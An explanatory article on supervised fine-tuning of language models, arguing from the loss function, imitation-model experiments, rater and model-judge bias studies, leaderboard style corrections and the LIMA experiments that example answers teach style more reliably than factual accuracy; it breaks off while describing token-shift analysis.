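# Why fine-tuning language models on example answers teaches style more reliably than truthfulness

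## What training on example answers optimises

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is one of the steps developers use to turn a language model into a chat assistant. They start with a model that can continue any piece of text, collect a large set of example answers, and adjust the model until it gives those answers a high probability. The model's replies reliably take on the length, layout and tone of the examples, but the effect on accuracy is much less dependable. In many cases, a fine-tuned model gets facts wrong about as often as before, and it still produces hallucinations, which are fluent false statements presented as fact. Researchers have proposed several explanations, some of which compete, and in some experiments example answers did improve accuracy. To evaluate these explanations and results, readers need to know what quantity the training reduces.

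### From predicting text to answering requests

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. Given any text, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, developers feed the model text from web pages, papers and code, and adjust the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the larger model, pretraining and two shorter follow-up stages took about 47 days, and everything afterwards took about nine.

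The result is a base model. It has learned a lot about the world, since predicting the next word of an encyclopedia article is hard without that knowledge, but it does not consistently answer questions. Given a question on a line of its own, it may produce the answer, or it may produce four more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. In recent models, the boundary between base training and SFT has also become less clear. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning in a late stage of base-model training, so a comparison of a model before and after SFT does not always start from one trained without example answers.

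SFT continues the same kind of training on different text. Each training example is a demonstration, which consists of a prompt x and an answer y that the model should reproduce. The demonstrator is the person or other model that wrote the answer. One training step works as follows.

1. The developer feeds in the prompt followed by the demonstrator's answer, a sequence of tokens y_1 to y_T.
2. At each position t the model outputs p(y_t | x, y_1…y_(t−1)), the probability of the demonstrator's next token, given the prompt and the demonstrator's earlier tokens.
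3. The training program takes the negative logarithm of each of these probabilities and adds them up. The sum is the loss:

   L = −Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_1…y_(t−1))

4. It then works out how L would respond to a small change in each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers L.

A token to which the model already gives probability 1 adds nothing to the loss L. A token at 0.5 adds 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and one at 0.05 adds 3.0. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the sum of these losses equals the negative logarithm of that probability, as *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) shows in a short derivation. Lowering L therefore makes the example answer, word for word, a more likely reply to its prompt.

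In the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) give the same formula, describe it as the standard objective, and class it as behaviour cloning. Behaviour cloning means learning to act by maximising the likelihood of a demonstrator's recorded actions, which in this case are tokens.

### Matching the demonstrator

A single demonstration is one draw from what the demonstrator might have written. Let q(y | x) stand for the probability that this demonstrator would answer prompt x with y. Since −log p equals −log q + log(q/p), averaging over the demonstrator's answers gives

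average loss = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

The first term, the entropy, measures how varied the demonstrator's answers are and does not depend on the model's weights. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from demonstrator to model, the average of log(q/p) over the demonstrator's answers. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Training can only change the second term, so minimising the loss is equivalent to minimising the divergence. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) states this uncontroversial result as a proposition, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives it with a Bayesian argument.

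The formula has terms for the prompt, the answer, the demonstrator and the model, but none for whether the answer is true. Suppose the demonstrator is asked when Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize, and writes 1911, the correct year, 70% of the time and 1908 the other 30%. The loss is lowest for a model that also writes 1908 30% of the time, which has a divergence of zero. A more truthful model, which writes 1908 only 1% of the time, has a divergence of 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.01) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.99), or about 0.78 nats. The divergence grows without limit as the model's probability of writing 1908 approaches zero, because KL taken in this direction becomes very large whenever the model gives almost no probability to something the demonstrator does regularly.

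SFT can still teach true things, but only through the data, because the objective has no separate term for truth. If the demonstrator is always right, the best copy is too. Developers can also remove wrong demonstrations before training, which changes q.

The result also assumes a model flexible enough to match q exactly and unlimited demonstrations to train it on. Real datasets hold one or a few answers per prompt, and developers stop training early; Ettinger and colleagues made two passes over their SFT data. How a model answers a question outside the data depends on how it generalises from a finite set of examples, starting from its pretrained weights. The equation does not describe this generalisation, which is the subject of most of the disagreement. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, for example, knowledge and abilities come almost entirely from pretraining, while later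 training selects a format for using them. The derivation above does not imply this hypothesis.

### Where the improvement comes from in a 60-token answer

Even when the demonstrator is perfectly accurate, the loss spreads over all the tokens of an answer, and few of them settle whether the answer is right. Take an answer of 60 tokens, 59 of them wording and one a date, with probabilities invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Before training, each wording token has probability 0.5 and the date has 0.05. After some training the wording tokens stand at 0.8 and the date at 0.5. The loss on a token falls by the logarithm of the ratio between its new and old probabilities:

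- wording: 59 × ln(0.8/0.5) = 59 × ln 1.6 ≈ 27.7 nats
- date: ln(0.5/0.05) = ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats

About 92% of the improvement comes from wording. Even if the loss on the date had not changed, the total loss would have dropped from 43.9 nats to 16.2, and the run would have looked successful to a developer watching the loss curve. All these figures would be the same if the demonstrator had written a wrong year with the same starting probability.

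In this example the model learns the date as well as the wording, even though the date accounts for only a small share of the loss. The date became ten times as likely and gained about five times as much as any single wording token. *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) points out that, under the standard loss, unlikely tokens also have a stronger effect on the weights. The model computes each token's probability p from a score, and training pushes that score up in proportion to 1 − p, so the push starts at 0.95 for the date and 0.5 for each wording token. The combined push on the 59 wording tokens is roughly 30 times the push on the date, but the tokens don't compete for a fixed amount of learning, and training can continue until the date is nearly certain as well.

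Another difference between style and facts probably matters more, and it is visible only across many example answers. An opening phrase or the use of bullet points recurs in thousands of answers, whereas a specific fact, such as the year of a particular prize, may appear only once. Each repetition of a stylistic habit pushes the weights in a similar direction. Whether this is enough to explain how real models behave is an empirical question.

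Developers can also choose not to weight all tokens equally. Yu and colleagues write a generalised loss in which each token and each demonstration has its own weight, and they survey dozens of methods for setting those weights. Some methods focus on tokens with a high loss. One computes the loss only on the final answer, not the reasoning steps, which in the example above would mean training on little besides the date. But Yu and colleagues point out that probability or loss alone cannot distinguish a hard step from noise. An unfamiliar true date and an unfamiliar false one can have the same loss, so weights based on loss or probability can focus training on factual claims without distinguishing true ones from false ones.

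### Style, truthfulness and answer quality

Style means the features of an answer that can change without changing what it claims, such as length, layout, tone and stock phrases. Truthfulness means not stating falsehoods, so a model can be truthful by answering correctly or by abstaining (saying "I don't know" or otherwise declining to answer). Answer quality is broader than either and covers how well an answer does what was asked, including its correctness, reasoning and usefulness. Four possible replies to the question about Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize show how one of these can change without the others.

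| Reply | Truthful? | Useful to the person asking? | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1911." | Yes | Yes | Plain |
| "Great question! Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1911, this time in Chemistry." | Yes | Yes, with some context | Polished |
| "Great question! Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1908, this time in Chemistry." | No | No, it misleads | Polished |
| "I don't know which year it was." | Yes | Hardly | Plain |

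The two polished replies differ only in the year, so someone who does not already know the date cannot choose between them. The plain reply and the abstention are equally truthful but differ greatly in quality. The table also shows why making an answer longer rarely changes only its style. "Great question!" adds nothing that could be false, but "this time in Chemistry" adds another claim that could be wrong.

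The table omits calibration because it is a property of many replies taken together, not of a single reply. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. A calibrated model can still be wrong quite often, as long as its confidence is low on the kinds of questions it often gets wrong. Matching a demonstrator does not guarantee calibration. In the earlier example, the copy gives 1911 a probability of 0.7 because the demonstrator wrote it 70% of the time, whether or not 1911 has a 70% chance of being correct.

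Some developers check style and factual correctness separately. For *Soro* (2026), a Tajik-language chatbot, developers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate 40,000 demonstrations in a "teacher-like" style. Native speakers then reviewed a sample of several hundred on four criteria, including factual correctness and consistency of style. Many studies rely instead on one overall preference between two answers, which measures quality only partly and not very consistently. In *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers independently judged the same 50 pairs of answers to ordinary requests and agreed on 80% of them. On 50 pairs of summaries, they agreed on 60%, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

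SFT is usually followed by further training, such as reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own answers and is trained on the scores they receive. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from a second model that predicts human preferences. In RL with verifiable rewards, they come from a check, such as running code against tests. The SFT loss covers every token of the example answer, including its facts, so it is too simple to say, as Verma (2026) does in the practitioner's handbook *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, that SFT teaches form and preference tuning teaches taste.

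Models can be taught to abstain through example answers or through RLHF. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (NVIDIA, 2026) mixes abstention training into RLHF, while Ettinger and colleagues include demonstrations in which the assistant declines because it lacks the information or tools for the task.

### Who writes the demonstrations

If the best possible outcome of SFT is a copy of the demonstrator, it matters a good deal who the demonstrator is. In 2022 the demonstrators were mostly people. OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with human-written demonstrations of tasks such as summarising, translating and answering questions. Paid annotators still write some demonstrations, and forum users supply others, usually without meaning to. For example, Banerjee and colleagues fine-tune some of their models on the preferred replies in a dataset drawn from Reddit. Researchers sometimes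 write small sets themselves.

Human-written answers are slow and expensive to collect, so from 2023 projects such as Alpaca used answers from a stronger model instead. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) recounts this history and notes that a model trained this way inherits the stronger model's errors.

Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human-annotated example costs about $1.30, while a model-made one costs one cent for ordinary requests and two cents for summaries. The human figure comes from an earlier project's crowdworker bill and covers preference data, where people compare answers; writing a good answer from scratch presumably costs more. At every budget where they tried both sources on ordinary requests, the model-made data did at least as well. But they measured performance by how often another language model preferred the trained model's answer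 to a reference answer, so the result shows that model-made data can cheaply train a model to give preferred answers, but not whether those answers are true.

For the Olmo 3 models that answer directly, Ettinger and colleagues assembled an SFT set of 2,152,112 prompts and replaced older answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers from GPT-4.1. The set for the smaller of the models that reason at length before answering has about 2.27 million prompts. Alibaba's QwQ-32B wrote the code and instruction-following answers, and DeepSeek R1 wrote those for chat and safety.

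How they checked answers depended on what a program could verify. They ran code against test cases written by GPT-4.1, and kept an instruction-following answer only if it met the stated constraints. The other filters they list remove answers with problems such as unfinished reasoning, excessive repetition and mentions of rival developers, but none checks factual statements in chat answers against a reference.

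NVIDIA's practice is similar. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes SFT on more than 18 million samples. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B wrote the mathematics answers, DeepSeek R1 wrote the competitive programming answers, and GPT-OSS-120B and two Qwen3 models wrote the general chat answers. Going by its step count and batch size, the run could have used at most about 213 billion tokens, which is under 1% of the 25 trillion used in pretraining but still a lot of training. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), about 700,000 of the conversations come from two copies of GPT-OSS-120B, one playing the user and the other the assistant.

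Much of the evidence on SFT and accuracy comes from model-written demonstrations and applies to human-written ones only by inference. A model used to write demonstrations has usually been trained on much the same web text as the model being fine-tuned, and its style is very uniform. Human experts write less uniformly, can look up a date, and may know things that appear nowhere in the pretraining data. Their demonstrations could be better for accuracy, since more of them may be correct, or worse, if they contain facts that the model has no basis for.

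## How style and accuracy come apart, and why readers miss it

In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned small open models on answers from ChatGPT, and some reported that their models nearly matched it. Vicuna's developers, for example, claimed 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested this kind of claim by training their own imitation models and evaluating them with both human ratings and benchmarks that have known answers, which gave sharply different results.

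### The ChatGPT copies

Most of the demonstrations came from the web. The team gathered about 50,000 conversations that users had posted on ShareGPT, about 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. The team fine-tuned GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion. The experiments used between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT text.

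Seventy-one crowd workers compared pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from a copy and one from ChatGPT, without knowing which was which. They picked the better one or called a tie. The team used 255 prompts and took the majority of three votes on each. The workers rated about 70% of the copies' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

Gudibande and colleagues also measured how closely the copies' answers resembled ChatGPT's. Because ChatGPT can answer the same question differently each time, they compared its answers with a second set of its own, which gives a rough upper limit on the similarity to expect from a copy.

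| Resemblance to ChatGPT's answers | LLaMA before training | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | ChatGPT's second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list where ChatGPT did | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph where ChatGPT did | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

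By the end of training, the imitation models used lists almost as predictably as ChatGPT did. They learned its tone even faster, and stopped improving on tone by 20 million tokens.

Accuracy did not improve along with style. On Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions answerable from Wikipedia, the 7B model's score fell from 17 to 10 after training on the broad mixture, and the 13B model's fell from 20 to 15. ChatGPT scored 31. The copies also did not improve on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, or on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Adding more ChatGPT text did not raise scores on any of the three benchmarks, but starting from a larger base model did.

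One answer in the paper shows how the two results can both be true. The researchers asked how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE (these are reinforcement learning algorithms). ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and consisted of an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary. The copy's answer had the same three parts and the same assured tone, but the researchers judged it completely inaccurate. For example, it stated that standard REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, but standard REINFORCE has no critic.

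### Broad and narrow imitation

A second dataset gave the opposite result. The team took ten question-and-answer pairs from the Natural Questions validation set, showed ChatGPT five of them at a time, and asked it to write similar but distinct ones. This produced 6,000 pairs with answers a few words long. Fine-tuning on them raised the 7B model's score from 17 to 22 and the 13B model's from 20 to 27. These gains closed about a third of the gap to ChatGPT for the smaller model and nearly two thirds for the larger.

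Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers can raise accuracy, but the same base models improved or got worse depending on which answers they were trained on. Narrow imitation copies the stronger model on one kind of task, while broad imitation tries to copy it on everything people ask. The broad dataset was much larger, but its examples were spread across many kinds of request. When the researchers sorted 50 of the ShareGPT requests by hand, only about one in six was a general question, and the rest included writing, code and brainstorming. Gudibande and colleagues argue that ChatGPT had learned far more from the web than LLaMA had, and that a dataset perhaps a thousand times smaller than the pretraining text could not make up the difference across every topic.

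That explains why broad imitation failed to help, but not what the model learned from the 6,000 pairs. It may have learned facts, since ChatGPT modeled the pairs on real benchmark questions and some of the test answers could well have appeared among them. Or LLaMA may already have had many of the answers from pretraining and learned from the pairs what kind of reply the benchmark requires, a bare name or date. In that case the improvement on a factual benchmark came largely from learning a format. Checking whether the gains fell on test questions whose answers occur in the training pairs could help separate the two explanations, but the published scores do not break this down. Still, 6,000 pairs seems a small number for teaching trivia in general, so the second explanation probably accounts for a good part of the gain.

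### Whether the copies learned only style

Gudibande and colleagues head one part of their paper "Imitation Models Learn Style, Not Content". The reasoning behind the heading runs roughly as follows:

1. Crowd workers rated the copies close to ChatGPT.
2. On the benchmarks, the copies were no better than the base models they started from.
3. If the copies had gained anything beyond style, the benchmarks would have registered it.
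4. Therefore the workers were responding to style.

The third premise is the weak one. The base models often ignored what the prompt asked for, but the copies trained from them stayed on task. Doing what was asked is part of answer quality, and readers are right to reward it, but a trivia quiz doesn't test for it. The paper's conclusion is more precise than its heading, since it lists "instruction adherence" along with style and persona among the things imitation improves. The copies also produced less toxic text than LLaMA on a test designed to elicit it, because they had learned to decline some requests as ChatGPT does. Declining changes the content of an answer, so it doesn't count as style either.

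The human ratings and the benchmarks also used different prompts. The workers judged answers to 255 general requests, from which the researchers had removed coding questions because crowd workers could not review them reliably. The benchmarks used trivia, exam questions and code. A model that is bad at trivia can still write a good birthday message. The most direct way to test whether readers overlooked errors would be to fact-check the answers they rated, but the paper's evidence is the actor-critic example and the benchmark averages.

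The falls from 17 to 10 and from 20 to 15 are poor evidence that the models lost knowledge. Natural Questions uses exact match, which gives credit only when the model's answer matches a reference answer, so a copy that has learned to reply in friendly full sentences could lose points on questions it knows. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the decline to a tension between conversational training data and the benchmarks. Worked examples in the prompt show a model the expected form, but the paper gives their number as three in one place and zero in another, so it is unclear whether the models had this help. The absence of any gain is better supported, because it also held on MMLU, where the answer is a choice among four options and a chatty manner should matter less.

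Mistakes inherited from ChatGPT cannot explain much of the broad copies' shortfall, because ChatGPT scored 31 and the copies scored 10 and 15. Using ChatGPT rather than human demonstrators matters more for the style result. ChatGPT's uniform style is presumably easier to copy than the habits of several hundred annotators, so SFT on human answers might teach style more slowly than it appears to here.

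The base models were weak even by the standards of 2023. LLaMA was sometimes trained to reproduce ChatGPT's descriptions of things it had barely encountered, which would have happened less often with a base model that knew more. Developers have since had much more success training models on the worked reasoning of stronger ones, so the paper's title is too sweeping about imitation. Its narrower result holds up better. Training on a large and varied set of example answers made these models far more like ChatGPT in manner and better at following instructions, but didn't improve their scores on any of the knowledge or coding tests.

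### What human readers go by

Readers can partly judge what a person knows from how they write. Someone who can write a detailed, well-organised page about reinforcement learning has usually studied it. SFT weakens that connection. Once 98% of a model's answers have an authoritative tone, readers can no longer rely on tone to tell which ones are right.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured the effect of tone directly. They began each prompt with a hidden instruction to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively and persuasively. Crowd workers then checked each answer for seven kinds of error. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers annotated about 300 of the answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

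| Instruction to the model | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the answers became more assertive, the researchers found more factual errors and the crowd workers found fewer. The rate at which workers found errors was more than half the researchers' rate for cautious answers, but about a tenth of it for assertive ones. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong, which may explain their lower true error rate.

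The researchers knew what they were testing for when they annotated, and their subset was small, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But the gap is large, and a likely reason is that workers spent little time on each pair of answers. The researchers told workers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but paid them £0.60 per pair. Median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies that workers typically spent less than three minutes on each pair.

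In the same study, Hosking and colleagues had a separate group of workers give each answer an overall score from 1 to 5. Factual errors lowered this score much less than refusals did. More assertive answers also tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.68), though this may be because better answers sound more assertive. These findings matter beyond this study because researchers usually use overall scores and preference votes to show that an SFT dataset works. The case for LIMA, a 2023 model that Meta fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, relied heavily on such scores and votes.

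The length of an explanation has its own effect on readers. In an experiment reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), people read a model's answer to an exam or trivia question, along with its explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Most did not know enough to judge the exam questions themselves. To test the effect of wording, the study showed 179 participants explanations at three levels of stated confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure") and three lengths. For one of the models, the long version had a median of 115 words and the short one 34. The shortest version, with a median of nine words, gave only the answer and the level of confidence.

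Longer explanations made people more confident that the answer was right, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability with AUC, the probability that a reader puts more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Participants scored 0.57 with nine-word explanations and 0.54 with explanations about a hundred words longer, and the statistical test favoured no difference between them.

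The models' own probabilities did much better, with AUCs between 0.75 and 0.78. They contained information about which answers were doubtful that the default explanations left out. Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matched its internal confidence, by keeping only the ratings where the two agreed. Readers became better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So a confident tone is useful to readers if the model uses it only when there are grounds for confidence, and training that makes every answer sound equally sure removes that usefulness.

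References may have a similar effect. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a small study with repeated rounds of rating, evaluators tended to treat dense answers with many references as good, whether or not the references were credible.

### Model judges have similar habits

Researchers often replace human raters with a language model because it is quick and cheap. Banerjee and colleagues used such a judge in their cost comparison. When Gudibande and colleagues had GPT-4 compare their copies with ChatGPT, its ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers', with only a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT, even though a model that knows more than a crowd worker might be expected to judge more strictly.

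*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) separately tested how five features of an answer affect judges' preferences: length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. A language model rewrote answers to increase one feature at a time. Because rewriting can introduce other changes, the model then rewrote each altered answer to undo the change, and the study compared the two rewritten versions. It used 100 questions per feature to test four reward models (the models that supply the scores in RLHF) and three general models acting as judges. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human preference.

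Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Reward models disagreed most on vagueness and jargon, over 50% of the time. The preference for vague answers matters most for truthfulness, because errors are hard to find in an answer made of broad statements, and such an answer is also of little use. The models chose the list version in 89.5% of pairs, but people liked lists too, so reward models disagreed with them only about 15% of the time. The study used human preference as the standard, so it did not count a bias shared by people and models as an error.

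Some of the bias probably comes from the training data. In the preference data behind the four reward models, annotators chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none. Bharadwaj and colleagues then fine-tuned the reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated version was always the rejected answer. Afterward, the models disagreed with people on 32.5% of pairs, down from 39.4%, and the average difference between how often models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 percentage points to 10.0.

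*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested whether layout alone sways language models that judge answers. It used 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown (headings, bold type and bullet points) and one in plain prose, so a fair judge should call a tie. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose markdown minus the share in which it chose prose, so zero means no preference. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68 and Llama 3.3 0.40, while GPT-4o was nearly neutral at 0.10. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose markdown only 57% of the time on average, against 73% to 97% for the four biased judges, but two people are too few to settle whether markdown really is easier to read. The paper's results on length are harder to use because its summary contradicts its scores.

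Soumik also tested ways of making judges more reliable. In the best one, the judge was asked to reason step by step and score each answer on five criteria, including accuracy. The judge then compared the answers again in the opposite order, and a changed verdict counted as a tie. On 400 pairs with human votes, this raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people by 11.5 percentage points, to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5 points, to 71.0%. But agreement with human voters is a doubtful target if the voters overlook confident errors.

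### Correcting the votes for style

Public leaderboards face this problem on a large scale. On Chatbot Arena, visitors ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. In 2024 the site began to estimate how much of each model's rank came from style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the method. The usual ranking gives each model a strength β and fits these strengths so that the probability of A beating B is

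P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The corrected version adds a term for style:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γz)

Here z is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is how much voters reward that difference. The regression estimates γ from all the votes together. For length, z is the difference between the two token counts divided by their sum. An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gives a z of about 0.02, while 40 against 20 gives 0.33, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. Headings, bold type and lists each have their own term.

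Length mattered most. With the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) applies nearly the same method to votes from users of the company's own chat app, 89% of whom had a college degree. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the alternative won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Two models that tend to write long answers dropped in the ranking after corrections for length, markdown and loading time: Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to eighth.

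These figures come from observed votes, so they cannot show that length itself won the votes. A longer answer may contain reasoning or detail that the shorter one lacks, in which case the regression would remove credit the model had earned. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and propose randomised trials to address it. *compar:IA* (2026), from the team behind the French government's leaderboard, likewise reports that stylistic bias is difficult to separate from genuine preference.

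Scale AI found that users preferred answers that took longer to load, even after its regression accounted for length and formatting. The company suggests that people may read a long wait as a sign of careful thought, or that something it did not measure could explain the pattern. If slower models gave better answers, the correction would penalise them for it. The corrected ranking can stop a model from winning by writing more, but it rests on the votes of people who mostly did not check the facts, so a model can still win with a confident mistake.

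## The hypothesis that fine-tuning teaches only a format

The models trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up a manner of answering without getting better at trivia. They may have had little else to learn, as the superficial alignment hypothesis implies. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named the hypothesis and gave its usual wording. Under this hypothesis, a model gains its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment then teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people.

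"Alignment" here means all the training that turns a base model into an assistant, including RLHF. The "subdistribution of formats" is one part of the range of texts a base model might write after a question. On this view, fine-tuning moves nearly all of the probability to that part.

The hypothesis consists of two claims, from which Zhou and colleagues draw a prediction:

1. Knowledge and abilities come almost entirely from pretraining.
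2. Fine-tuning selects the format in which the model uses them.
3. Therefore a fairly small set of examples is enough to turn a good base model into a good assistant.

LIMA tested the prediction, which is the easiest part of the hypothesis to test. A successful result is consistent with the two claims but does not prove them, because a thousand examples could be enough to teach a format even if a million would also teach facts. The word "almost" also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since nobody specified how much knowledge fine-tuning would have to add for the hypothesis to be false.

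### One thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on 1,000 demonstrations, totaling about 750,000 tokens, using the ordinary supervised loss and no reinforcement learning. Of the demonstrations, 750 came from the web: 400 from Stack Exchange's question-and-answer forums, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, and 150 stories and poems from a Reddit writing forum. According to the paper's table of sources, the researchers wrote another 200 and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks, editing some of them slightly. The paper's introduction, however, describes all 250 of these as handwritten.

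"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" used varied prompts but kept the answers uniform in style. It took top-voted answers from Stack Exchange and dropped any that were shorter than 1,200 characters, longer than 4,096 or written in the first person. The answers written for the paper kept to one tone and often acknowledged the question before answering it. If the hypothesis is right, much of the data's usefulness comes from this uniformity, because a format should be easier to learn when every example follows it.

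Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. These figures include ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of comparisons.

These four models had different base models from LIMA, so it is hard to tell how much the fine-tuning affected the results. For a fifth comparison, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LIMA's own base model, the 65B LLaMA, on the 52,000 model-written examples in the Alpaca dataset. The workers tended to prefer LIMA's answers, even though LIMA was fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples.

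Two smaller experiments also suggest that a few examples can bring out an ability the model already has. LIMA was trained without any conversations, and it failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten test conversations. A version retrained with 30 sample conversations added failed on 1 of 46. LIMA also struggled to write documents with a specified structure. Adding six examples, such as a product page with named sections, was enough for it to write a marketing plan under the headings the user requested, although the training data contained no marketing plans.

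### What a preference vote can show about knowledge

When someone asked LIMA for a shakshuka recipe, it listed peppers, onions, spices and oven temperatures. LIMA's thousand fine-tuning examples can contain only a small fraction of the facts it used to answer 300 varied prompts, so nearly all of that content must have come from pretraining. The experiment supports the first claim of the hypothesis to that extent.

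This doesn't mean the content was correct. The workers chose the answer they found more satisfying, and nobody asked them to look anything up. The researchers also graded 50 answers themselves and rated half of them excellent and 88% at least adequate, but they judged whether each answer met the prompt's requirements. The paper does not measure factual accuracy.

In one sample conversation from the LIMA paper, the model writes about travelling back to watch the Apollo 11 landing and mentions Neil Armstrong's first step on the Moon. When the user asks a few turns later for a description of the scene, the model gives the correct US Eastern time for the first step, 10:56 p.m., but has Buzz Aldrin take it, with Armstrong following. The piece is fiction, so the mistake deserves little weight. But even if pretraining supplied the fact, the fine-tuned model did not use it reliably.

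The experiments on training data have a related weakness. Zhou and colleagues trained 7B models on sets of 2,000 examples and had ChatGPT rate the helpfulness of the models' answers from 1 to 6.

- Diversity: training on Stack Exchange, with its varied questions, gave significantly higher marks than training on wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question. The two sites differ in other ways too, as the researchers acknowledge.
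- Quality: filtered Stack Exchange answers gave marks about 0.5 points higher than unfiltered ones.
- Quantity: increasing the filtered data up to 16-fold gave no improvement.

Under the grading instructions given to ChatGPT, a clear, complete, detailed and insightful answer gets a 5 if it is poorly organised. To get a 6, an answer must use headings, bullet points or numbered lists. None of the descriptions of the six marks mentions whether the answer is true. The "quality" filter also selected partly for style, since it removed answers for their length and for using the first person. The plateau is therefore good evidence that a model learns to lay out a helpful-looking answer from about 2,000 examples, but the model's accuracy could have risen or fallen without much effect on the marks.

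The same study found that the training loss is a poor guide to how people or ChatGPT rate the model's answers. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it is lower when a text is more predictable to the model. As training went on, LIMA's perplexity on 2,000 unseen Stack Exchange answers got worse, while ChatGPT's ratings of the answers LIMA wrote got better. The researchers saw similar trends in smaller models and chose the final version by hand, using 50 prompts. A likely explanation is that many passes over the same 1,000 answers made the model assign too much probability to particular wordings. This would raise the loss when a forum user phrased something differently, but people reading the model's own answers wouldn't notice it.

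### Checking each token against the base model

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked for more direct evidence of what fine-tuning changes. Their method, token-shift analysis, measures how likely the base model would have been to write each token of a tuned model's answer.

1. The researchers give the tuned model a question and let it write a complete answer, always taking its most probable next token.
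2. For each position in that answer, they give the base model the question and everything the tuned model had written up to that point.
3. The base model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The researchers rank these and look up the rank of the token that the tuned model chose.
4. If the token ranks first, they call the position unshifted. Ranks two and three are marginal, and anything lower is shifted.

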